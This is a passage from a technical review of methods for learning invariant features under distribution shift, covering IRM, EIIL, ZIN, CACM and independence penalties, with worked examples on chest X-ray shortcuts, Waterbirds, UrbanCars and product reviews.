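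If the loss is the error rate and the variance of the risks has weight $\beta$, the V-REx objective is $0.10+0.30+0.01\beta$ for the marker and 0.50 for the shadow, so the shadow has the lower objective when $\beta$ exceeds 10. IRM's constraint also excludes the marker, for the same reason it excludes colour in Coloured MNIST.

Two hospitals are enough here because a model's risk is a linear function of how often the marker matches the diagnosis. If the risk is the same at 90% and 70%, it is the same at every percentage. If the marker's frequency can vary separately among sick and healthy patients, the developer needs at least three hospitals.

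Now suppose the marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time in both hospitals. The marker-only model errs on 10% of images in each, and the chance of pneumonia given a marker is also the same. The variance penalty is zero, IRM's constraint holds, and the representation is independent of the domain. No other method that compares the two hospitals can do better, because two different causal stories produce exactly the same data:

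1. The shadow determines the diagnosis with 75% reliability, and the diagnosis determines the marker with 90% reliability.
2. The marker determines the diagnosis with 90% reliability, and the diagnosis determines the shadow with 75% reliability.

A doctor would dismiss the second story immediately, but no amount of data from these hospitals could rule it out. If it were true, the marker would be the right feature to use.

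Several recent papers establish general versions of this limit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which the label shifts the spurious features by an amount that can differ between domains. If the shift is the same in all training domains, the causal features cannot be identified, however large the sample. The paper's sufficient condition for identifying the causal features, like the earlier result for IRM, requires more domains than spurious dimensions, though fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

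*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, if the domains differ enough, a set of measured variables passes a test of invariance exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. One of the conditions for this result, descendant activation, requires that the relation between the label and any set containing one of its effects differ between at least two domains. The constant marker violates this condition, so the shadow and the marker together would pass the test. The condition could hold only if the diagnosis influenced the use of markers differently in at least one hospital.

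*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* similarly requires that adding spurious predictors create associations that differ across domains. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) illustrates this with simulations in which two sets of features are invariant across two domains, but only one remains invariant when a third domain is added. In the pneumonia example, a third hospital where the marker matches the diagnosis 60% of the time would also leave only one invariant set.

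#### How much the domains need to differ

Small differences between domains take a lot of data to detect. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, halving the differences in the spurious shifts quadruples the data needed. They simulated 20 features, and a method had to find the 4 that were causal. When the domains barely differed, it found 20% of the causal features, no better than random guessing. With larger differences, it found all of them. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised the score from 70% to 100%.

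In Coloured MNIST, IRM and ordinary training both did better when the training domains differed more. With no difference between domains, IRM scored 61% in the worst group and ordinary training scored 54%. With a large difference, the scores were 84% and 76%. Ordinary training improved by almost as much as IRM, so most of the gain did not depend on using the domain labels. IRM's seven-point lead when the domains did not differ also needs an explanation other than the labels, since they carried no information about colour in that case.

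Even with enough varied data, finding the causal features may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find these features but no efficient algorithm can, if a certain problem in sparse recovery is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and they list several kinds of structure that make the search easy. Statistical testing is another obstacle. Patel found that two natural designs for an invariance test, intended to reject valid sets 5% of the time, rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

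### Inferring domains from a model's mistakes

Sometimes the data mix several sources and nobody recorded which example came from where. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, that constructs domains from the data:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two artificial domains so as to maximise the IRM penalty of the reference model.
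3. Train a new model with an invariance method, treating the artificial domains as real.

For a model with a single output score, step 2 in effect separates the examples that the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the reference model uses only the marker, the marker matches the diagnosis in every example in one artificial domain and in none in the other. The shadow matches the diagnosis 75% of the time in both, so step 3 selects the shadow, even if the marker was equally reliable at every hospital.

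Creager and colleagues prove that this split is the best possible when the reference model relies solely on the spurious feature. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a model. In the pneumonia example, it produces the majority vote of scanner, marker and shadow. Separating that model's correct and incorrect predictions gives the following domains:

| Feature | Matches the diagnosis where the reference model is right | Matches where it is wrong |
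|---|---|---|
| Marker | 93% | 41% |
| Shadow | 79% | 14% |

Both features now look unstable, the shadow slightly more so. Penalising dependence on the scanner while training the reference model would help here. The marker would then determine every prediction, and the split would clearly expose it. But this works only because the marker is a stronger predictor than the shadow.

EIIL therefore assumes that the feature the reference model relies on is spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that in pooled data one feature matches the label 75% of the time and another 85%, independently within each class. The 75% feature may be causal, while the other matches the label 80% of the time in one hidden domain and 90% in the other. Alternatively, the 85% feature may be causal, while the other matches the label 80% of the time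 in one domain and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled data. Theorem 1 generalises the example to any such mixture, showing that another process, in which some of the spurious features are causal, could have generated the same data.

They tested this on Coloured MNIST and on a variant, MCOLOR, in which colour is causal and shape spurious. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Domain labels | Coloured MNIST | MCOLOR |
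|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the causal feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did well when the strongest feature was spurious and failed when it was causal. IRM did well in both cases because the domain labels distinguish them.

### Using other variables to divide the data

A developer may lack domain labels but know when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues' ZIN method uses such an auxiliary variable, $Z$, to learn how to divide the data. It chooses the division that gives the largest invariance penalty while training the model to make that penalty small. Suppose the marker matched the diagnosis for every patient in the first year and for 80% in the second. The average is still 90%, but dividing the images by date reveals the change.

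$Z$ must meet two conditions. Once the causal features are known, $Z$ must give no further information about the label, and for every spurious feature, some division of the data based on $Z$ must change that feature's relation to the label. Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and that violating either one leads the method to choose the wrong features. $Z$ therefore can't be a direct cause or effect of the label. It also can't be the identity of each example, because a division could then sort the examples by label and make every feature look unstable. This is the theoretical objection to EIIL, which assigns each example to an environment separately.

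The CelebA task was to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities when smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN received annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. Its accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. The choice of variable also mattered on a land-cover task, where ZIN scored 66.1% in an unseen region when it used location, but 62.5% when it used climate, which itself helps to predict land cover and so violates the first condition.

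*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes TIVA, a method that looks for a substitute for $Z$ within the input. TIVA divides the data using features independent of the label. For example, a date printed on the X-ray may be unrelated to the diagnosis but indicate when the use of markers changed. If the marker is equally reliable whatever else the image contains, the input may contain no such substitute.

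Their proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph makes them so. This is plausible for separately measured features but less so when a network can combine them. In the pneumonia example, the marker and the shadow agree for 70% of both sick and healthy patients, so whether they agree is independent of the diagnosis. But the shadow matches the diagnosis in 96% of the images where they agree and 25% of those where they don't. A network that split the data by agreement would therefore make the causal feature look unstable. The impossibility result still applies, and the proof avoids it by adding the assumption of faithfulness.

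### Hidden causes of both the input and the label

A different problem arises when an unrecorded variable affects both the input and the label. Suppose blood pressure $X$ is the sum of the effects of age $H$ and diet $V$, neither of which was recorded, and a patient's health risk is $Y=X+H$. All variables have mean zero, and age and diet are independent. Age has variance 1 in both training hospitals, while diet has variance 1 in one and 3 in the other.

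Blood pressure has a true effect of 1 on the health risk. But it also indicates age, so the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is 1.5 in the first hospital and 1.25 in the second. The causal feature therefore violates IRM's constraint. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, replace the requirement that the gradient of the loss be zero in every domain with the requirement that it be equal in every domain. For a coefficient $b$ and squared error, the gradient is proportional to

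$$\mathbb{E}_e[X(Y-bX)]=1+(1-b)\,\mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$$

The two values are equal only at $b=1$, the true effect, because $\mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$ is 2 in one hospital and 4 in the other. At $b=1$, the mean squared error is 1 in every hospital. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives $b=1.33$, which has lower errors of 0.56 and 0.78 in the two hospitals. However, its error exceeds 1 in any hospital where the variance of diet is above 5. The causal predictor is therefore not the best choice for small shifts, as Bellot and van der Schaar also point out.

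The practical method adds the variance of the gradients across domains to the average risk. The result about the causal effect requires domain labels, additive and invertible mechanisms, and enough variation between domains to make the solution unique. A separate robustness guarantee drops the causal assumptions but covers only weighted combinations of the training distributions, where the weights sum to 1 and some can be negative. If the marker matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases in one training domain and 70% in the other, weights of −3 and 4 give the new hospital's 10%. If it matches in 90% of cases in both, every combination gives 90%, so the guarantee does not cover the new hospital.

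The X-ray experiment used training domains in which 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray collection, and a test set in which only 10% did. The proposed method scored 63.1% on the test set, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training, 58.6% for IRM and about 50% for guessing. Ordinary training had scored 91.6% on the training domains, so most of the loss from the shift remained. On heart-failure records with age removed, the proposed method scored 77.6%, against 75.4% for ordinary training.

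#### Imperfect records of a hidden variable

A noisy record of the hidden variable, or proxy, can help with either problem. Suppose technicians record whether each X-ray shows a marker, in notes that are not part of the image. They are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to anything else. Among sick patients, 97% of those whose notes mention a marker have one, compared with 69% of the others. If the developer penalises dependence on the notes within each class, a marker-only representation therefore incurs a penalty of 0.28, instead of 1 with perfect records. A larger weight on the penalty can compensate for its smaller size. With unlimited data, a representation has zero penalty only if it is independent of the marker itself within each class.

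This no longer holds if there are three kinds of marker and the notes have only two possible values, because some differences between markers leave the notes unchanged. Methods that use proxies to adjust for hidden causes face the same difficulty. Earlier methods require completeness, meaning that the proxy carries enough information about every variation in the hidden variable. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) replaces completeness with a weaker condition. It groups hidden values that the proxy cannot distinguish, and requires the mixture of values within these groups to vary sufficiently across domains.

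Other assumptions remain. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) describes earlier work that assumes domains differ only in how common each value of the hidden variable is. A hospital that also buys a new scanner would violate this assumption. *When Shift Happens* (2025) notes that another approach requires the values of the hidden variable to overlap between domains, which excludes a hospital whose markers are all of a kind absent from training.

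## Controlled experiments with recorded attributes

The 2025 benchmark comparison by Vuong and colleagues used data sets that record each image's domain but not its spurious attributes, so it could not test a penalty on a recorded attribute. That requires data in which researchers know the attribute and control how often it accompanies each label. Veitch and colleagues built such data from text in 2021. Makar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues built theirs mainly from images in 2022. The networks in all three studies are old, so the accuracies are of historical interest, but the comparisons between penalties are still useful because each experiment keeps the network fixed and changes the training method.

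### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds in 2019 by pasting birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. They chose the backgrounds based on the label, so the correct constraint is independence from the background within each class.

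Makar and colleagues made their own version with gulls and warblers. The background matched the bird 90% of the time, and they flipped 1% of the bird labels and 1% of the background labels at random. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network (ResNet-50) and tested it on sets where the background matched the bird at different rates. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new splits and new combinations of bird and background. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

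Their method reweights the data to imitate the unconfounded distribution and then penalises any remaining dependence on the background. It did best under shift, and its lead was largest on test sets that differed most from the training data. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting alone did best.

The within-class penalty did worse than the weighted one, even though its constraint is also correct. Makar and colleagues suspected that the cause was the shortage of examples per batch described earlier. When they tested different batch sizes, the weighted penalty gave far higher accuracy in batches of 16, and the within-class penalty's results varied more at every size.

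They also removed parts of their method one at a time. Weighting the loss and the penalty during training made the largest difference. Discarding models that fail the MMD test on held-out data gave a smaller gain, mostly in robustness. A version that enforced the penalty strictly without weights was fairly robust but inaccurate. This fits their proof that an unweighted penalty on correlated data forces a choice between accuracy and invariance.

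In a second experiment, the background matched the bird only half the time during training. Every method was robust, as the theory predicts. The penalised models still scored higher, both on data like the training set and under shift. Makar and colleagues had expected this from their complexity bound.

That second result depends on using clear background images. Many of the original water scenes contain small ponds that mostly reflect the surrounding trees, so Makar and colleagues had selected 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes and generated about 19,000 variants of them. With the full set of backgrounds, no method was clearly best in the uncorrelated experiment, though the findings for correlated training data were mostly unchanged.

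### Chest X-rays

For a more realistic test, Makar and colleagues used the CheXpert X-rays with patient sex as the attribute. They sampled the training data so that 30% of the patients had pneumonia, including 90% of the women and 10% of the men. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data | Drop |
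|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.10 |
| Within-class penalty | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.02 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.05 |
| Weights only | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.17 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.09 |
| V-REx | 0.60 (0.038) | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.03 |

The weighted penalty scores highest under shift. It leads weighting alone by about three standard errors, but leads the within-class penalty by less than two.

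The 13-point lead over ordinary training probably overstates the benefit, because that baseline scored unexpectedly low. In data sampled this way, 75% of the pneumonia patients and under 4% of the healthy ones are women, so a model using only sex would have an AUROC of 0.86 on data like the training set. Ordinary training should pick up this correlation, yet it reached only 0.71. With a standard error of 0.063, some runs may have failed, so weighting alone is the fairer comparison.

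If a model's scores were independent of sex within each class, its AUROC would be the same on both test sets. With the weighted penalty, AUROC fell by 0.10, so the model's scores still depended on sex. With the within-class penalty, it fell by only 0.02, but from a much lower starting value. The most accurate model under shift was therefore not the most invariant one. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some dependence and recommend human audits where the attribute is sensitive.

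### Two attributes at once

Kaur and colleagues asked what happens when two attributes shift together. They built three image data sets with one attribute of the causal type, which depends on the label, and one of the independent type, which doesn't:

- **MNIST:** Colour follows the same scheme as in Coloured MNIST. The digits are also rotated by 15° in one training domain, 60° in the other and 90° in the test domain.
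- **Small NORB:** These are photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting goes with the category in 90% and 95% of training images and is unrelated to it in the test domain. The camera's horizontal angle (azimuth) varies by domain.
- **Waterbirds:** Background matches the bird 95% of the time in training. A filter darkens half the training images, and every test image shows rain.

Their method, CACM, applies a separate constraint to each attribute. The table gives test accuracy for the first two data sets when each attribute shifts alone and when both shift together. C-MMD is the within-class penalty using the domain instead of the attribute.

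| Method | MNIST: colour | MNIST: rotation | MNIST: both | NORB: lighting | NORB: azimuth | NORB: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% | 65.5% | 78.6% | 64.0% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| V-REx | 30.3% | 62.1% | 23.3% | 64.7% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% | 65.8% | 76.9% | 61.0% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 69.6% |

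CACM scores 70.4% on colour, close to the 75% maximum set by the label noise. IRM scores 50.0% (standard error 0.1 points), the same as a model that has learned nothing useful.

With both shifts, CACM leads by 14.5 points, but its accuracy of 54.1% is only about four points above chance. The other methods score below 50% because colour is misleading in the test domain. Rotation explains some of CACM's drop in accuracy, since the test angle never appears in training and no method exceeds 62.5% when rotation alone changes.

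In the rotation-only and azimuth-only experiments, CACM had no more information than the other methods, and its advantage nearly disappeared. It led by about two points on azimuth and was level with several other methods on rotation.

#### Two figures for Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, Kaur and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. CACM scored 84.5% when only the background shifted. For the version with weather, the paper reports 70.5% in the main results but 84.5% in an appendix.

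The lower figure is almost certainly correct. According to the main text, CACM leads by about six points, and the next best method, Mixup (which trains on blends of two images), scored 64.7%. The 84.5% in the appendix matches the score for the background shift alone, so it looks like a copying error. Kaur and colleagues' latest revision, from May 2024, still contains both figures.

The 14-point fall from 84.5% to 70.5% probably occurred because rain appeared only in the test set. CACM received the weather labels, but the training images were all either normal or dark. As with the rotated digits, the penalty was therefore computed without any examples of the new value.

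### Correct and incorrect constraints

These comparisons mix two things: knowing the attribute and choosing the right constraint for it. A further test on small NORB separates them. Kaur and colleagues gave the lighting labels to four versions of the penalty:

| Constraint on lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent overall | 72.7% |
| Independent within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent within each class | 79.7% |
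| Independent within each class and domain (correct) | 85.4% |

Even the worst of these beats the 66.7% that IRM achieved without lighting labels. Knowing the attribute therefore added at least 6 points here, and choosing the correct constraint added another 6 to 13. On MNIST, where the digits come from the same distribution in every domain, conditioning on the domain as well made almost no difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

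The table understates how much the incorrect constraints can reduce accuracy, because each figure comes from a well-chosen penalty weight $\lambda$. When Kaur and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 100, accuracy with a penalty that conditioned only on the domain fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct constraint hardly changed. That stability is expected if the causal features satisfy the correct constraint, because raising $\lambda$ then adds no penalty for using them.

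They also swapped the two attributes, so that CACM treated lighting as independent of the label and azimuth as dependent on it. With both shifts, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, barely above that of ordinary training. The drop is about two standard errors, so it is weaker evidence than the table above.

#### A test with three types of shift

Small NORB contains no confounded or selected attributes. To cover these, Kaur and colleagues generated artificial data in which the input is just two numbers, the causal feature and the attribute. The causal feature lies between 0 and 1, and its range divides into equal bands, one for each label. They made three versions:

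- **Causal:** The attribute equals the label in at least 90% of training examples. In the test domain it never follows this rule, and is instead the distance between the label and 1.
- **Confounded:** A hidden variable raises both the label and the attribute. It equals 1 in 25% of training examples and 75% of test examples.
- **Selected:** The training data mostly contain examples in which the attribute and the label add up to 4. The test data contain only examples in which the attribute is one more than the label.

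The experiments compared enforcing independence within each domain with enforcing it within each class and domain. The within-class constraint did better on the causal and selected versions, while the within-domain constraint did better on the confounded version. These results match the predictions from d-separation, and the comparison is the most direct test of the claim that no single constraint suits every shift.

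The confounded version has a complication, however. In training, the hidden variable usually raises the label by one, but in the test domain it has no effect on the label at all. A predictor that uses only the causal feature to identify the band is therefore right 77.5% of the time in training and 100% of the time in the test domain:

$$0.75+0.25\times0.1=77.5\%$$

Its risk is not invariant, and $P(Y\mid X_c)$ changes between domains, although the theory assumes it stays fixed. The result still shows which penalty helps when the hidden variable stops mattering, but it is less informative about risk invariance than the other two versions.

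#### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues found a similar pattern in product reviews. Besides the test with altered words described earlier, they built two tasks from real Amazon reviews, using the star rating as a record of sentiment:

1. **Is the product clothing?** The product influences what people write, so the label causes the features and the matching penalty is the within-class one. There were 157,616 training reviews.
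2. **Is the review helpful?** Readers vote after reading the text, so the features cause the label. The matching penalty is the unconditional one. There were 58,393 training reviews.

In both tasks, Veitch and colleagues arranged the training data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had label 1. For clothing, they did this by choosing which reviews to include. For helpfulness, they required more votes for a positive review to count as helpful than for a negative one. Sentiment therefore affects the helpfulness label directly, rather than only sharing a cause with it. The unconditional constraint is still right as long as the features that make a review helpful are unrelated to sentiment. Veitch and colleagues warn that these features may share a cause with sentiment in practice, in which case the penalty removes too much.

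They trained BERT with each penalty at strengths from 0 to 128. The first test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predictions changed. Predictions changed less in models with a lower value of the matching penalty. The second test varied the link between sentiment and label in the test data. The accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell steeply as the link reversed, and dropped below chance on the helpfulness task. Accuracy fell much less in models trained with the matching penalty, but these models were slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

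On MNLI, where the within-class penalty had improved the worst group, the unconditional penalty did no better than ordinary training.

The within-class penalty worked well in these experiments but poorly in those of Makar and colleagues. Batch size could explain much of the difference. Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 texts per batch, so each class has hundreds of examples when the classes are balanced.

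### What information each method received

On MNIST and small NORB, CACM received the colour or lighting labels, but the competing methods received only the images and the domains. CACM's lead on those data sets therefore reflects both the extra information and the method's constraints. Kaur and colleagues acknowledged this and ran further tests in which every method could use the attributes. For these tests, they redefined the domains so that each contained a single attribute value or combination of values.

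On Waterbirds with weather, the results were mixed:

| Method | Domains based on background | Domains based on background and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| C-MMD | 52.3% | 45.9% |
| GroupDRO | 53.1% | 40.9% |
| DANN | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| Mixup | 64.7% | 50.3% |

GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group, and DANN is the domain-adversarial network. With the finer domains, DANN scored 57.7%, the best of the 15 methods compared with CACM but about 13 points below CACM's 70.5%. On the artificial data of the causal type, the best competing method with attribute-based domains scored 75.0%, and CACM scored 89.3%.

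Kaur and colleagues conclude that a method needs the causal graph as well as attribute values. One of their results complicates this. When each domain contains a single attribute value, C-MMD requires the representation to be independent of the attribute within each class, which is the correct constraint for this shift. Yet it scored 67.9% on the artificial data, 21 points below CACM. CACM also conditions on the original domain, but this should not matter here because the causal feature has the same distribution in every domain.

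In theory, the two methods enforce the same constraint, so the graph cannot explain the gap between them, but the way each computes its penalty might. For the artificial data, Kaur and colleagues replaced the MMD with a simple difference in means, which is easier to estimate. The tests on small NORB are better evidence for the value of the right constraint, because in those tests only the constraint changed.

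### Choosing a model without test data

Every method has settings that developers must choose, such as the penalty weight and the learning rate. They usually try several values and keep the model that is most accurate on held-out data. If those data come from the training domains, this procedure favours models that rely on the shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, for example, a developer would keep the colour predictor and discard the shape predictor.

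Kaur and colleagues followed earlier work and instead selected models using held-out data from the test distribution. For each method, they tried 20 random settings, repeated the search three times and kept the best models. On MNIST and small NORB, they trained every model for a fixed number of steps to limit their use of the test domain. On Waterbirds, they also used the held-out data to decide when to stop training.

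A developer who has never seen the test domain can't choose settings this way. Doing so raises the accuracy of all the methods, including ordinary training, which scored 30.9% on the colour shift here but 10.0% when Salaudeen and Koyejo used standard selection. The comparison treats the methods alike, but the accuracies are higher than a developer should expect. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings from the training domains alone, IRM and V-REx did no better than ordinary training.

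Recorded attributes make it possible to select a model without data from the test domain. Makar and colleagues do this by applying the same weights to the held-out data that they use in training. In Coloured MNIST, these weights make colour match the label half the time, so the colour predictor's accuracy falls from 85% to 50% while the shape predictor's stays at 75%. Selection then favours the shape predictor, and the criticism of test-domain selection does not apply to their results.

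Their rule tests whether the average MMD over five held-out samples differs from zero. With only five values, the test can easily miss a real dependence if the samples vary a lot, so a noisy model could pass. The remaining dependence on sex in the chest X-ray experiment shows that passing the test does not guarantee invariance.

Veitch and colleagues plotted the results for every penalty strength instead of choosing one. The plots show that the benefit isn't limited to one lucky setting, but a developer would still need another way to decide which model to use.

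### No hidden attributes

In all three papers, the method received a record of every attribute that the researchers had deliberately linked to the label. Kaur and colleagues came closest to testing an unrecorded attribute, since some competing methods received records of the background but not the weather. But weather was unrelated to the type of bird, so using it as a shortcut would not have improved a model's predictions.

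The chest X-rays and product reviews surely contain other shortcuts that nobody recorded. The experiments could not reveal them, because the researchers changed only the link between the label and one chosen attribute. If a metal marker helps predict pneumonia in the CheXpert training images, it probably helps in the test images too, since both come from the same collection. A model that relied on the marker would get a higher AUROC in the shifted test and look more robust than it is.

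A direct test would need two attributes that correlate with the label. For example, researchers could add a small coloured mark to the Waterbirds images, make it match the bird 95% of the time and give the method only the background labels. They could then reverse only the correlation between the mark and the bird. The pneumonia calculation in the previous section suggests that the penalty could make the model worse here.

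## Unrecorded shortcuts and field data

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran a test much like this one, with a semi-transparent watermark instead of a coloured mark. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Alavi removed shortcuts by editing the training images. For example, giving every image a random background makes the background independent of the label. The training loss also penalised predictions that differed between an image and its edited version.

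An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of images correctly when only the watermark was misleading, and 66.5% when the background was misleading too. Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy to at least 93.4% when both were misleading, but lowered it to 93.5% when only the watermark was. Similarly, randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading.

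The harm was much smaller than in the pneumonia example, where removing the scanner raised the error from 29.5% to 90% when the marker link reversed.

### Losing a helpful shortcut

A simple linear model explains the difference. Suppose the features are independent within each class, and a feature that matches the label with probability $u$ gets the weight $s=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$. For an input whose causal feature points to the right label, the prediction is correct when

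$$s_c+\sum_{\text{matching}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j>0$$

The sums include only the shortcuts that training has not removed. In the pneumonia example, the scanner and the marker each have a weight of 2.2 and the shadow has 1.1. If only the marker is misleading, the total is $1.1+2.2-2.2=1.1$ and the prediction is correct. If training removes the scanner shortcut, the total becomes $1.1-2.2=-1.1$ and the prediction is wrong, because the marker's weight is unchanged and the scanner no longer offsets it.

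If the scanner and the marker both mislead, removing the scanner raises the total from −3.3 to −1.1. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy in the worst group never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although accuracy in other groups can fall. Every group is classified correctly once the causal feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. A shadow that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time would have a weight of 2.9, so removing the scanner alone would be enough. A pretrained network can probably recognise birds easily, which would explain the small side effect on the watermarked images.

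Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory and draft the proofs, so the experiments are a useful check. One experiment added four artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time, and trained a network with each combination of them removed in turn. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0% with none removed to 70.9% with all four removed. But when training removed a shortcut that had indicated the correct label while another still indicated the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

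Groups whose misleading shortcuts were already gone lost 8.5 points when a further shortcut was removed, contrary to the prediction that they would be unaffected. Alavi attributes the drop to images in which the animal itself was hard to classify and the model had needed the matching shortcuts to get the right answer.

### UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found the same pattern with methods that use attribute labels. They built UrbanCars by pasting cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban car types, such as sedans, from rural ones, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other within each class.

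The table shows the methods' accuracies when they received labels for the background but not the object. These accuracies are calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| Method | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Domain-independent training (DI) | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
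| Subsampling (SUBG) | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |

Every method improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds and reduced it on unusual objects. Subsampling, which discards images until the labelled groups are the same size, made the background independent of the car type in the training data. The network's accuracy on unusual objects was then only about 56% whatever the background, so it had stopped using the background.

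The side effect was more severe in the opposite experiment, where subsampling with labels for the object only reduced accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.2% to 32.9%.

Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies the other. All eight combinations of method and label raised accuracy when both attributes were unusual, which agrees with Alavi's theorem about the worst group. A developer who looked only at the worst group would see an improvement and miss the damage in other groups.

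Labels for both attributes largely solved the problem for DI, which then scored between 86.8% and 89.4% in the three groups. Subsampling had too little data, because the rarest combinations contain 10 images each and equalising all eight groups leaves only 80 images for training. Its accuracy on data like the training set fell to 71.1%.

None of these methods uses an MMD penalty, but subsampling enforces the same independence in the data, and the hidden shortcut still harmed that method's predictions.

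### Looking for shortcuts without labels

EIIL, the method that splits the data according to a reference model's mistakes, depends on which shortcut the reference model uses. Li and colleagues showed that this shortcut changes during training. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

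| Method | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one pass | 91.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two passes | 74.0% | 88.7% | 45.9% |

One extra pass reversed which shortcut EIIL suppressed, and the same happened with Just Train Twice (JTT), which also uses a reference model's errors. Even these results relied on more information than a developer would have, since Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data to decide when to stop training.

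Their own solution trains a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut, using images in which they altered that shortcut, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, accuracy was at most 5.9 points lower than on data like the training set. The method needs no labels for individual images, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) presents a method that first identifies the relevant shortcuts and then uses them to train a robust model. As Alavi describes the result, it is enough to remove a sufficient set of shortcuts, not all of them. This matters for independence penalties because each additional attribute divides the training data into smaller groups.

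A newer approach uses other AI models to propose shortcuts. Alavi's system compares images that a classifier gets wrong with images it classifies confidently, uses a vision-language model to describe both sets, and tests whether editing the differences changes the classifier's scores. On UrbanCars, it identified both the background and the object as shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with the benchmark's own tools for swapping them, and to 72.0% with a general image editor, which is the only option for most real data. Across the data sets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the true background.

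Automatic edits can also damage the causal feature. When 5% of the edited training images in the watermark experiment had the wrong bird, worst-group accuracy for the network trained on random backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Auditing a finished model by altering its inputs can miss shortcuts when the model relies on several at once. In a test with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed a prediction because the others outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the model's score revealed all eight. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns more generally that checking a model against known shortcuts does not establish that it uses meaningful features.

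#### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images in the carton class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the class's validation images do. An ordinary network (ResNet-50) classified only 48% of these validation images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

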